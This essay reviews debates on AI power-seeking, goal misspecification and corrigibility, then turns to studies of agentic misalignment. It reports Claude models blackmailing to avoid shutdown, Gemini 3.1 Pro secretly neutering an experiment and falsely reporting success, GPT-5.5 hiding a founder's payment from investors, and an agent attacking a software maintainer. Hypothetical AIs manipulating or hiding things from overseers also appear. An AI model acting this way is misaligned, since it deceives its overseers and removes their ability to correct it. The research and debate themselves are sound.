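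Gallow's result is strong against anyone who argues from ignorance alone. But his assumption that each liking is independent of the others excludes most of what people would recognise as a goal. If an AI likes a world with a thousand paperclips because of the paperclips, it will probably like a world with two thousand. That gives it a use for steel that an AI with unrelated likings lacks. Clark makes a related reply about survival. Shutting an agent down early makes it less likely to achieve a goal that takes time, and this doesn't depend on any theory about random goals. He concedes that the resulting incentive to avoid shutdown is of unknown size, which is not enough to predict what the agent will do.

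Tarsney also starts from ignorance of what the AI wants but finds more truth in the thesis. He assumes that every outcome is equally likely to be a favourite, that the AI could have any set of preferences, and that it does not value everything equally. He doesn't assume that how much it values one outcome is independent of how much it values another. He counts an agent as more powerful when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries, meaning sets of outcomes with a probability for each. Someone with $1,000 can leave $500 unspent and do whatever someone with $500 can do.

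He proves that an AI with random goals is more likely than not to choose one position over another if it offers everything the other does and something extra. If extra resources would improve the AI's chances of success whatever its goal, it is practically certain to choose them, and it will accept at least a small risk to get them. Staying alive usually counts as having more power too, because a living agent can get about the same result as a dead one by doing nothing, and it can also act.

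Real choices usually mean giving up some options to gain others, and Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank all such choices in a way that predicts what an unknown AI will do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an AI could be in one of two positions. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving a 1/6 chance for each of the others.

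An AI that hates one outcome and likes the other three equally prefers the position that rules out the bad one, because it is then certain of a good outcome, compared with a 5/6 chance in the other position. An AI that wants only one outcome prefers the position that gives it a 1/2 chance of that outcome instead of 1/3. Someone who knew nothing about their goals couldn't say which position gives an AI more power.

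The uncertainty mostly disappears when an AI has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost for certain. Tarsney argues that this chance would tempt most agents of the kind he studies, unless they already expected to do very well without such power or trying to get it had very serious downsides. In a world with many powerful parties, none of which can hope for near-absolute power, he thinks convergence may be little help in predicting what an AI will do. The thesis therefore matters most if an AI could gain such power, which is also when being wrong about its goals would do the most harm.

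### From useful power to human disempowerment

Thorstad separates three claims that the argument often runs together:

- Power would help many agents to achieve their goals.
- Many agents would pursue power.
- Many agents would pursue it so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity.

He is sure money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Gallow makes the same point with an example that doesn't involve crime. Being a billionaire would help him, but he isn't trying to become one, because it would take too much time and he would probably fail.

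A defender of the worry can answer that people hold back because of values an AI might lack. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to care far too little about avoiding human disempowerment, or want something else enough to outweigh that harm.

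Suppose the AI in the factory example considers any attempt to seize control as bad as losing a billion paperclips, because of the harm to people. It would still try if its chance of success were above roughly one in a thousand, because success would gain it a trillion. If it considered the harm as bad as losing a trillion paperclips, it would never try. A little concern for people is therefore unlikely to stop an AI that could gain a great deal, unless that concern grows with the possible gain or takes the form of a flat refusal.

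Thorstad (2026) adds in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an AI may have many goals at once. Staying on might help with one and conflict with another, such as respect for what people want. A catastrophe would also badly harm many goals. For example, an AI that wants to run a popular restaurant needs customers. To show that AI systems would resist shutdown even when their actions were leading to catastrophe, one would have to show what their goals are and how they weigh them.

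Gaining power also does not always take it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all want the same toppings, and each would give way if anyone asked for something else, so each has complete power over the pizza. But when agents want different things and won't give way, one can get what it wants only if the others cannot stop it. An AI competing with people for land or electricity would be in this position.

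Clark describes how an AI could disempower people without taking resources from them. Suppose an AI wants the greatest total welfare for ten million people, and ten overseers can switch it off. Killing the population would defeat its goal, but manipulating the ten overseers would affect only one person in a million. If this let the AI carry out its plans without interruption, it might judge the harm to them worthwhile.

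His argument assumes that the AI adds up everyone's welfare, that only the overseers are harmed, and that the AI sees no value in having them correct it. An AI that thought it might be mistaken would have a reason to leave its overseers in charge. An AI's confidence in its own goal is therefore a source of danger, even when the goal is good.

### Does a capable AI have to be a maximiser?

The most alarming versions of the argument assume that the AI is a maximiser, always wanting more of what it values. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that no physical machine fully maximises a utility function, because the calculations are too large. She describes a range of goal-directed systems, with an ordinary thermostat at one end. A thermostat that also opens and closes the windows is further along, and one that pays for research and builds a mining empire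 to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit is near the far end.

Many useful systems could fall in the lower part of this range. Grace imagines a household robot that follows a huge number of rules, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. Together the rules could keep a house tidy without leading the robot to look for strange new ways to make it tidier.

Companies have reasons to build more goal-directed systems, since these need less supervision. But customers have a reason to avoid maximisers if they cause trouble whenever someone specifies their goals slightly wrong. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules over staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways. Grace still expects companies to build systems that are more goal-directed than is best for society, because other people would bear some of the damage.

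Another argument for expecting maximisers is that inconsistent agents lose out. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, thinks bananas and oranges equally good, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. A trader could give it an apple, then charge it a little to swap the apple for a pear and a little more to swap the pear for an orange. The trader could then swap the orange for a banana at no charge, and charge again to swap the banana for the apple. The agent would end up with the apple it started with and less money. Training or competition might eventually leave only consistent agents.

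Tarsney doubts that this shows that highly optimised agents must be maximisers, although his own proofs assume agents that maximise expected utility. Grace questions whether an agent that tried to become more consistent would always succeed. For example, the fruit lover might decide that oranges are only as good as pears, and its preferences would still be circular.

An AI can also have consistent preferences without always wanting more. For example, an AI that wants one million paperclips and doesn't care about any beyond that maximises a utility function that stops rising at one million. So even if pressure to be consistent turned every capable AI into a utility maximiser, their goals could still have limits.

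Some researchers want to build agents that do not fit the mathematical model. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed agents whose preferences are deliberately incomplete, so that for some pairs of outcomes they neither prefer one nor find the two equally good. Clark accepts that his argument does not apply to such agents. Thorstad thinks that solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance, which would give a company in a hurry a reason to avoid them.

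How far ahead an AI's goals extend also matters. Grace notes that a player who mostly wants to win the timed chess game in front of her should not spend the time gathering resources to invest in better chess. Similarly, an AI that cares only about finishing today's task has little use for a steel business that would take ten years to build. But people may want AI systems to run businesses or research programmes for years, and so could train them to care about distant results.

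Grace wrote that nobody had established how strong the pressure towards maximising is, or how strong it would have to be to cause a disaster. Tarsney expects developers to build more agentic systems, because these could replace human labour and be worth a great deal of money. He notes that language models are not very agentic by themselves but can drive software that makes a plan, carries it out and adjusts it based on the results. Such a system may start with a limited task and no goal beyond it. Its behaviour under pressure, such as when someone tries to shut it down, is therefore better evidence about it than a theorem on random goals.

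## Would a system clever enough to take over also understand what people meant?

A machine that seeks resources is a threat only if it would use them for something people object to. In the paperclip story, the machine gets such a goal by mistake, because somebody asks for one thing and it pursues another. Many critics think the story fails here, since a machine able to outwit every government should be able to work out what a request meant.

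The fear of a machine that takes wishes literally draws on older stories, such as that of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded the study of feedback and control, applied this fear to machines in his early 1950s book *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He compared a machine that learns to a genie, which is not obliged to decide as people would have.

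### Brilliant and foolish at once

Steven Pinker gave the best-known reply in *We're told to fear robots*, a 2018 Popular Science article adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*. He discusses the usual examples, such as an AI that floods a town because it was told to keep the water behind a dam at a certain level, and one that puts everyone on dopamine drips because it was told to make people happy. Pinker calls these stories self-refuting. They assume that people gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI would give it control of everything without testing it, and that an AI able to rewire brains would be so "imbecilic" that it misreads a simple request.

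Pinker argues that intelligence includes working out what a speaker intends and choosing actions that balance several aims, so engineers could not build a very intelligent machine and forget to add these abilities. He says a robot told to "kill the light" would take out a pistol and shoot it only in a television comedy.

He also argues that developers build AI gradually, testing and correcting it as they go, so a tendency to take words too literally would show up on small jobs, where mistakes do little harm. He quotes Stuart Russell, who said that civil engineers don't talk about building "bridges that don't fall down" because they just call it building bridges.

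Elsewhere in the same essay, Pinker weakens his case by arguing that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with motivation. This is a good answer to the idea that clever machines will naturally want to dominate. But if goals are separate from intelligence, great intelligence only guarantees that a machine will know what the speaker meant, and the machine might still want something else.

Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, a later essay on Wiener's book, separates knowledge from purpose more clearly. It describes knowledge as patterns that correspond to how the world is, and purpose as a process that acts to close the gap between the present state and a goal state. By these definitions, a machine's understanding of what its programmers meant is knowledge. That knowledge affects what the machine does only if what they meant is also part of the goal state,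 or if knowing it helps the machine reach that state.

Pinker could answer that nobody would leave out the goal of doing what people mean, since customers want machines that do. That may well be right, but it is a claim about how engineers will build and train these systems, and it doesn't follow from what intelligence is.

### Loosemore's argument from self-doubt

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, goes further than Pinker and argues that such a machine would contradict itself. His "Maverick Nanny" is an AI that makes people happy by force, an idea he found in published warnings, including one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research group that has long argued that advanced AI is very dangerous. In MIRI's version, a superintelligence finds it easier to alter people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars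 than to build a world they would enjoy. Loosemore remarks that most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed this, and that it is odd to call the same proposal superintelligent when it comes from a machine.

He also retells an argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Yudkowsky imagined an AI whose idea of happiness came from a program trained to recognise smiling faces. Once powerful enough, it might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces, because the program would count them as smiles. Hibbard objected that an AI able to control the galaxy could surely tell a tiny smiley from a human face.

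Yudkowsky replied that a machine has only its code, and that Hibbard was imagining a ghost in the machine, a sensible spirit who reads the code and corrects the programmer's mistakes. Loosemore answers that no ghost is needed, because programmers could add code that compares the machine's plans with what they say they intended. Yudkowsky had considered this and thought it a very good idea, but he warned that a machine told to satisfy its programmers might find it easiest to rewire their brains. Loosemore asks why it would do that before checking whether they approved. He thinks Yudkowsky has simply assumed that the machine puts efficiency above its instruction to check.

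Loosemore's main argument can be set out in five steps:

1. The Nanny concludes that a forced dopamine drip is the best way to carry out its instruction.
2. Its programmers tell it that this conclusion comes from an error in its design.
3. The Nanny is highly intelligent, so it knows that its own reasoning can go wrong.
4. To carry on, it has to treat its conclusion as beyond question anyway. Loosemore calls this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility".
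5. A mind that knows it makes mistakes and acts as if it cannot make them has a contradiction at its core, which no coherent superintelligence could tolerate.

He supports the third step with a list of things any such machine would know about itself. Many of its abstract concepts have vague edges. New information can overturn what it believes, and its probabilities may be off. Engineers may still be revising the methods it reasons with. And because its computing power is limited, it has to cut some searches short, so a conclusion can depend on where it stopped.

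A machine that ignored strong evidence about its instructions would presumably ignore strong evidence about other things too, such as whether its factory was on fire. It is hard to see how such a machine could have become powerful. Loosemore thinks a machine with this flaw would notice it and redesign itself to put the code that checks its plans somewhere secure. He concludes that even the worst-designed AI of this type would never become a Maverick Nanny.

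The argument depends on what the Nanny is mistaken about. Suppose the programmers wanted happiness in the ordinary sense but gave the machine the goal of keeping dopamine high in every human brain. Their protest is excellent evidence that they wanted something else, but no evidence that a dopamine drip will fail to raise dopamine. A machine that doubted itself would check the dose, the supply chain and its own arithmetic, and then go ahead. If its goal were happiness in the ordinary sense, which includes people having some say over what happens to them, the protest would show that the plan was failing, and a sensible machine would stop.

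Loosemore has a good answer to stories in which a machine has the right goal but reasons badly about it. His argument doesn't rule out a machine with the wrong goal. He insists that he assumes nothing about human values and asks only for logical consistency, and the dopamine machine meets that requirement.

He also says the frightening stories all assume one AI design, which stores its goals as explicit statements and calculates a score for every possible state of the world. The alternative he describes is a system of many small elements that adjust to one another until they satisfy a large number of weak constraints at once. Its goals would be spread through the whole system and sensitive to context, so one badly written statement could not corrupt them all. He says people work this way, so there are about seven billion working examples of this design and none of the other.

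Today's language models are much closer to his second kind. They are networks of billions of numbers that training adjusts, and nobody writes their goals in code. The story of a disastrous mistake in wording a goal therefore fits AI less well than it did in 2014. But the agent that collected useless keys was also a trained network, and it still learned a goal its designers did not intend.

### Knowing without caring

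Defenders of the worry usually sum up their reply with the title of a 2013 essay by Rob Bensinger of MIRI, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". A superintelligent genie would understand the wish, possibly better than the person who made it, but its actions would depend on its own goals.

Bensinger had in mind a machine that starts simple and improves itself. In the central passage of his argument, quoted in Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), programmers write the first version's goal without fully understanding human values, and their imperfect understanding keeps shaping what the machine does long after the machine understands those values perfectly. Bensinger argues that telling the machine to replace its goal with a better one once it was clever enough would not avoid the problem, because the programmers would have to write that instruction in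 code too, and would need to define "better" before anyone knew how.

Barnett usefully corrects the title by pointing out that the genie cares a great deal about the goal it was given, but not about what its makers hoped to achieve by giving it.

The stationery firm's machine could accurately describe what the owner wanted, down to the number of boxes she expected to sell in March. It could use the same knowledge to predict that she would try to switch it off if she saw the second factory being built, and to hide the factory from her.

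Humans are the usual example of minds that understand what their maker was aiming at and aren't moved by it. Barnett quotes a MIRI research agenda's observation that people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction don't conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent. Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, uses the same comparison in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, where he asks how an AI could be smart enough to defeat humanity and dumb enough to pursue a silly goal. His main answer is that plenty of smart people have goals that look just as arbitrary, such as fame or lots of sex. Evolution rewarded reproduction, but it produced people who want status and pleasure and who invented birth control.

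The comparison with evolution shows that learning what shaped you doesn't necessarily change what you want. It is weaker evidence about how often AI systems will understand what their developers wanted without caring about it. Natural selection had no intentions for our ancestors to respect, and it couldn't have made them care about genes because they had no concept of genes. Developers do have intentions, and according to *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, their systems learn human concepts very early.

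So the dispute is about whether a system that understands what people want would also be motivated to do it. A loyal assistant who receives a badly worded instruction does what her boss obviously wanted. A con man may understand his victim just as well and use that knowledge to empty her bank account. Understanding people makes both of them better at what they do, but it didn't make the assistant loyal or the con man dishonest.

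### When understanding people makes things worse

Karnofsky also describes how training could make an AI's understanding dangerous. Developers often have a person judge an AI's answers and reward the good ones, and sooner or later the judge will be wrong about something. Karnofsky's example is his own blog post arguing that relations between men and women were bad before people began farming. Suppose this claim is false, and an AI he is training says so, with strong evidence. He feels defensive and marks the answer as bad. When the AI tries again and agrees with his post, he marks the answer as good.

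Two rules would explain most of the rewards. One is to answer honestly and accurately, and the other is to work out what the judge will think is correct and say that. If the judge is wrong about 50 questions in 1,000, following the first rule earns 950 rewards and following the second earns 1,000, so training that favours the highest score favours the second rule. Only a system that understands people well can learn to follow that rule.

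Karnofsky thinks that having a panel examine every hundredth answer would not remove the problem, because a capable enough system would learn to please the panel too. He compares this to an employer who tries to reward work that helps the company but can only reward work that appears to help. He also mentions an early experiment in which a robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object.

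This is a serious problem for Pinker's point about testing, because a system that has learned to predict its judges might behave better while they are watching, which a bridge cannot do. But Karnofsky assumes that developers take no special measures against the problem, and that training will find the highest-scoring rule even if it is complicated. Honesty might be simpler to learn. He answers that "the truth" is a vague idea once questions involve values, and that a capable system would find the extra reward worth the extra complexity. Both are guesses about how training works, and experiments could show either to be wrong.

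On 20 September 2026, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker on X to defend his views in a public debate, saying that Pinker had done enough calling people like him paranoid and preposterous. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined because, he said, such debates are a spectator sport and a bad way to find the truth. He stood by his view that most of the catastrophe stories are preposterous, and his first example was the paperclip machine that uses people as raw material.

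In November, Pinker (2026) opened *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* with a different scenario, one of the endings of *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander helped to write. In this ending, a superintelligence waits until people believe they have made it safe. It cures most diseases and ends poverty, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people have become too much of an obstacle.

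Pinker's 2018 argument does not apply to *AI 2027*, because the machine in that story understands what people want. It knows exactly what they want to see and shows it to them for as long as that is useful. Someone who finds the ending absurd needs a different objection, perhaps that training would not produce the machine's goals, that people would notice them, or that the attack would fail. The old paperclip examples don't support Alexander's case either. He needs reasons to think that systems trained to be helpful would secretly want something else.

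### What language models changed

The older arguments assumed that a machine would get its goal first and learn to understand people later. A simple machine would not understand an instruction such as "be good to people", so programmers would have to write its goal by hand. By the time it could understand the instruction, it would be too powerful for anyone to change.

Barnett suspects that MIRI's researchers saw the problem this way because they expected machines to master ordinary language only shortly before they matched people at everything. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised someone else's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. Bensinger has since acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to reach the language ability of OpenAI's GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early.

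GPT-4, released in 2023, was far from able to take over, but it could tell that someone who says "I could murder a curry" is hungry. Developers therefore have systems that understand everyday wishes and are still easy to retrain, and they can use that understanding to set an AI's goals. For instance, they can ask a model which of two answers better fits a written list of principles, then train the next model on its choices. Anthropic's constitutional AI works roughly this way.

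*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* concludes that helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty are more likely to shape what current systems end up wanting because the systems have to learn early what people mean by these words. A system can still know what the words mean without being motivated by them.

Barnett's own argument is narrower than many readers took it to be. He separates three achievements:

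- An AI understands human values.
- People have a working function that tells them how good or bad an outcome is, about as reliably as an ordinary person could.
- An AI cares about making that function's score as high as possible.

He agrees that MIRI's researchers always expected a superintelligence to manage the first. He claims that GPT-4 went a long way towards the second, which MIRI had treated as hard, but not that it has managed the third. An AI that understood human values but lied about them, or kept quiet, would not give people such a function. GPT-4 usually gives reasonable answers when people ask it whether an outcome is bad.

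As evidence that MIRI expected this to be difficult, Barnett cites a Yudkowsky essay in which a person wishes for his mother to get further away from the centre of a burning building but doesn't specify that she should be alive and unhurt. He also cites a 2017 talk in which Nate Soares, another MIRI researcher, called a scene from Disney's *Fantasia* a fairly realistic picture of AI. In the scene, Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room. Barnett does not expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at a task like that.

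Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict human judgements. He thinks the hard part is getting something into an AI's preferences, and that the complexity of human values matters because it means there is more to get in. Soares likewise said that people had always expected an AI to be able to read Wikipedia and work out what humans value, and that "the hard bit is in making it care". Barnett answered that he had already said this himself and had not made the mistake they were correcting.

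Apart from the dispute over who said what, the two sides disagree about how much a usable value function helps. Designers once seemed to need an impossibly long description of everything people care about. Now a few lines of code could tell a machine to ask a language model what is good. One critic objected that a few lines of code could also tell it to call a random phone number and ask whoever answers, which nobody thinks would make a superintelligence safe. The person could not follow the machine's plans, and the machine would have no reason to care about the answer. Barnett's supporters replied that a language model built into the machine would be a much better judge than a stranger, because it would have the same information as the machine and think at the same speed.

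A more technical objection is that better knowledge makes every goal easier to specify, including the bad ones. A model that can precisely represent "what people want" can also precisely represent "what earns high ratings from people". If training tends to pick the simplest goal that fits the rewards, the result depends on which of these is now simpler. Language models' success at understanding instructions does not show which one that is.

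A year later, Barnett restated his point. He wrote that around 2015, many people who worried about AI expected designers to give a machine a specific goal, which it would follow rigidly to a disastrous extreme. Language models usually carry out instructions as the user meant them, so he thinks this fear was misguided, at least as a description of current systems.

He is right about everyday requests, and chatbots can also act on what they understand. A chatbot that gives five ideas when asked for "a few" does so because its developers trained it to act on what the phrase means. It may have acquired the goal of doing what people want, or some other goal that usually produces the same behaviour. To tell which, researchers have to look at cases where doing what people want and earning a reward require different actions, and some have built tests to do that.

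### How close to human values is close enough?

In his 2009 essay "Value Is Fragile", Yudkowsky argued that giving an AI nearly the values people want it to have may not be enough. He imagined a mind with almost all human values except boredom, the wish not to do the same thing again and again. Such a mind might find the single best experience possible and repeat it until the end of time. Most people would consider that future close to worthless.

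How much harm a small omission does depends on how the parts of human value combine. Suppose a good future has ten ingredients and an AI spends everything on the nine it cares about. The future loses about a tenth of its value if that value is the sum of the ingredients, but it loses all of it if each ingredient is necessary, as air and water both are for staying alive. Yudkowsky thinks at least some human values are necessary in this way.

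How much power an AI has also matters. A person with slightly odd values does little damage because neighbours, laws and a limited income get in the way. An AI with no rivals could push its version of a good life to an extreme, where small differences between its values and ours would have large effects.

Grace replies that people already disagree about what matters, and would probably go on disagreeing however long they thought about it. Human values therefore cover a range, and she argues that an AI whose values fell within that range would be no worse than a stranger with the same power. She adds that machines are good at learning complicated things from examples. A programmer listing everything that makes up a human face might well forget something, but programs that learn from photographs draw realistic faces with no features missing.

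This is a good reply to the idea that designers are bound to forget something crucial, but it works less well when a system searches for extremes. A program that draws a typical face stays close to the photographs it learned from. If it is asked for the most face-like image possible, it has to move away from those photographs, and it may produce something grotesque that scores very highly by its own measure. An AI searching for the best possible outcome runs a similar risk, while one asked for a decent outcome is more like the program drawing a typical face. Grace's doubts about whether capable systems have to be maximisers therefore matter here too.

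People in this debate also mean different things by "human values". Some mean what people say they want when asked. Others mean what people would want if they knew much more and had thought about it for a very long time. GPT-4 can approximate the first well, but nobody knows how to check an answer about the second. Barnett sees the second as an aspiration and thinks an ordinary person's judgement is enough to avoid disaster. He points to a passage in which Yudkowsky says he isn't demanding perfection either. Yudkowsky complains there that current techniques cannot even reliably produce a very powerful AI that refrains from killing everyone.

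Karnofsky sets the bar equally low. He would count it as a success to build very powerful systems that cure cancer, or put two identical strawberries on a plate, without endangering civilisation. Fragility matters less if survival is the standard. An AI's values could leave out boredom, beauty and most of what makes life interesting, and people would still survive as long as it cared enough about keeping them alive and letting them have a say.

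### Leaving the machine unsure

A machine's idea of human values may be slightly off. To deal with that risk, Russell, the source of the line about fetching coffee, has proposed that designers give the machine the aim of satisfying people's preferences rather than a fixed goal, leave it uncertain about what those preferences are, and let it learn from what people do. He and his colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, illustrated the idea with a small model called the off-switch game.

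A machine is considering some action, such as booking an expensive hotel for its owner. From what it knows, there is a 0.6 probability that she would like this, which would be worth +10 to her, and a 0.4 probability that she would hate it, which would be worth −20. The machine only wants what is good for her. It has three choices:

- It can act at once. On average this is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
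- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the booking and wait, leaving her free to switch it off. If she knows what she likes, she lets it go ahead in the good case and stops it in the bad one. On average this is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6.

The machine leaves its off switch alone and accepts being switched off because the person's decision would give it information it lacks about its own goal. Waiting for that decision is therefore its best option, even if nobody forces it to wait and it has no special respect for authority.

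Loosemore's Nanny also allowed for being wrong, but only about facts. Its goal was fixed, so that uncertainty gave it no reason to listen to its programmers. Russell's machine is uncertain about the goal itself, so a protest from its owner is evidence about what that goal is.

The benefit of waiting shrinks as the machine becomes more confident that she would like the hotel:

| Probability that she would like it | Act at once | Switch off | Let her decide | Gain from letting her decide |
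|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The gain from letting her decide is how much better that is than the better of the other two choices. Once the machine is certain, it gains nothing by asking her, and even the slightest disadvantage to waiting would make it go ahead.

The calculation also assumes that the owner never makes a mistake. Suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the booking is good or bad for her. In the first row, letting her decide is worth 6 − 14e, which is better than switching off as long as she is wrong less than about 43% of the time, so an unsure machine would defer even to a very unreliable owner. In the third row, letting her decide is worth 9.9 − 10.1e and acting at once is worth 9.7, so the machine does better to act at once if she is wrong more than about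 2% of the time.

This is not a problem if the machine's confidence is justified, because it would be overruling her only to give her what she really wants. It becomes a problem if the machine has learned from bad evidence or was built to learn the wrong thing. For example, if it treats what people click on as proof of what they want, more clicks will only make it surer of its mistake. Once a machine has learned everything it expects to learn from people, it no longer has a reason to defer to them, which writers at MIRI call the problem of fully updated deference.

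Barnett quotes a page about this problem on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. According to the page, writing a rule that would lead a machine to the right values once it had seen enough evidence may be much easier than writing down the values themselves. But up to 2017, critics immediately found a flaw in every formal proposal for such a rule.

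## How do current AI systems act when they know an action is unwanted?

An AI system could know what people want and still do something else. Researchers can partly test whether current language models do this, because the models can usually tell whether an action would be unwelcome. The researchers invent situations in which such an action would help a model finish its task or stay in use, and record what the model does.

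Many models write out their reasoning before they act. In these tests, researchers treat a model as knowing that an action is unwanted if it writes this in its reasoning or says so when asked. But the written reasoning may leave out what led to the choice, so researchers also look at what else the model could have done and whether its behaviour changes when they alter the situation.

### Blackmail in an invented office

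In 2025 Anthropic published tests of what it calls agentic misalignment. In the best-known test, a model handling email for an invented company learns that engineers are about to shut it down and finds an email about an affair that it could use for blackmail. In other tests, models could pass secret files to a competitor or cause someone's death. Models from several companies did harmful things in these tests.

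*Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's summary of its later work on the problem, reports that Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail up to 96% of the time. No Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has done so in this test. Opus 4's result suggests that a model can understand people well enough to blackmail them without being moved to do what they want. But the set-up pushes the model towards blackmail, and later studies have looked at how much that affects the results.

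*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) compares three similar tests. In the first, the model sees eight messages that set out the conflict, plus a note claiming that the harmful action is the only way to protect its goal. The second leaves out the note, so the model has to find the harmful option itself. In the third, it also has to open the messages in a mailbox. A model that misbehaves only in the first test may just be following the note's strong hint. The study also found that a model sometimes tries the harmful action early on, then changes course and refuses. Whether such a run counts as harmful depends on whether researchers score the first attempt or the final decision.

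Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) examined this with a specially trained version of Qwen3.6, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model used blackmail in 13 of 120 runs. When the researchers added a statement that the mailbox was a live company account, it did so in 8, 13 or 20 runs, depending on where in the prompt they put the statement. The statement therefore had no clear effect, though the model may not have believed it.

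*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail and espionage tests on models from four companies and found no harmful actions. It suggests that the tests have been public for so long that developers now train their models to refuse in these situations. In some blackmail runs, the model's answer also hit a length limit before it reached a decision, and the study counted these runs as harmless. The result is therefore weaker evidence of good character than it appears.

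### Why Claude did it, and what stopped it

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, the longer technical account of Anthropic's work, considered several explanations for the blackmail. Anthropic's safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or other parts of the training might have taught bad habits that spread. They now think the main cause was a gap in Claude 4's safety training, where nearly all the examples were ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. Faced with an office drama, the model seems to have continued the story by acting as AI characters in science fiction often do. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

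The researchers then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down temptations much like those in the tests. Its average rate of bad behaviour in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing somebody for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%. When more of the example answers discussed the ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%.

In a very different set of examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, and the AI gives a thoughtful answer. Three million tokens (word fragments) of this advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of refusals, even though the AI never faced a temptation itself.

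Claude Sonnet 4 had written the advice itself, using Anthropic's written principles. It could therefore explain the right course, at least with that help, but it had still chosen the wrong one in about a fifth of the tests. Practice in explaining the right course removed most of this bad behaviour. The quality of the explanations mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the principles more closely, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%.

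Kutasov and colleagues warn against relying on training that copies the test. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on temptations like those in the test, and its blackmail rate is near zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained this way. Training on the test can improve a model's score without changing much else about its behavior.

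### Overruling the people in charge

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new kinds of failure. In one scenario, a model is the research assistant on a fictional project to remove an AI's ability to represent its own inner states. It learns from old messages that it has already objected twice, and that the project lead has overruled it and restricted its right to post. The experiment will start that night.

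In one transcript, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that if it cancelled an experiment, the team would notice and restart it. So it secretly changed the experiment to have no effect, then reported that everything had gone well. When the project lead asked direct questions, it admitted this, writing, "I actively hid my actions to avoid detection."

The researchers ran this scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, hid its interference once. The other ten models never hid any interference in their 200 runs, but most of them sometimes blocked or changed the experiment without permission and told the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 13 of 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in 7.

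Gemini's behaviour is hard to explain as a misunderstanding, since Gemini reasoned about how to get round the team. It acted on something like a moral objection rather than a silly goal. The two versions of the understanding objection lead to different predictions in this case. A machine that followed its makers' wishes would have let the experiment run or complained openly, while one that trusted its own ethics might do what Gemini did, and its makers could not count on controlling it.

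In another scenario, GPT-5.5 sees evidence of wrongdoing but doesn't always act on it. It works on the laptop of a startup founder who is closing his company and has paid himself $35,000. In one run, it told 11 investors a figure that the company's lawyer had not approved, left the payment out of a reply to an investor who asked, and removed it from the records. It refused only when the founder asked it to invent a board approval, and it never mentioned the fraud, though it was able to recognise it. In another run, it noticed that the figure would mislead investors and refused to send it.

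Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures, so their figures don't show how often Gemini would sabotage real work. They also adjusted the scenarios for particular models, so another model's low score may only mean that nobody has found a situation in which it would misbehave. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. It hid its interference in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to mean much. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test would be harder to notice, especially if it never writes down the suspicion.

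Results about a named model can also go out of date. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a study of cheating under pressure in seven models, warns that companies update their models without notice. It recommends checking whether its results hold in records of agents doing real work.

Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. Lynch and colleagues describe an AI agent that proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used free software package. When a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent published an article attacking him to get him to reverse his decision.

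### Satisfying the scorer

In reward hacking, a system earns its reward without doing the task as its designers intended. The game-playing program that went round in circles collecting points was doing this. Such programs could not tell what their designers wanted, but today's models often can.

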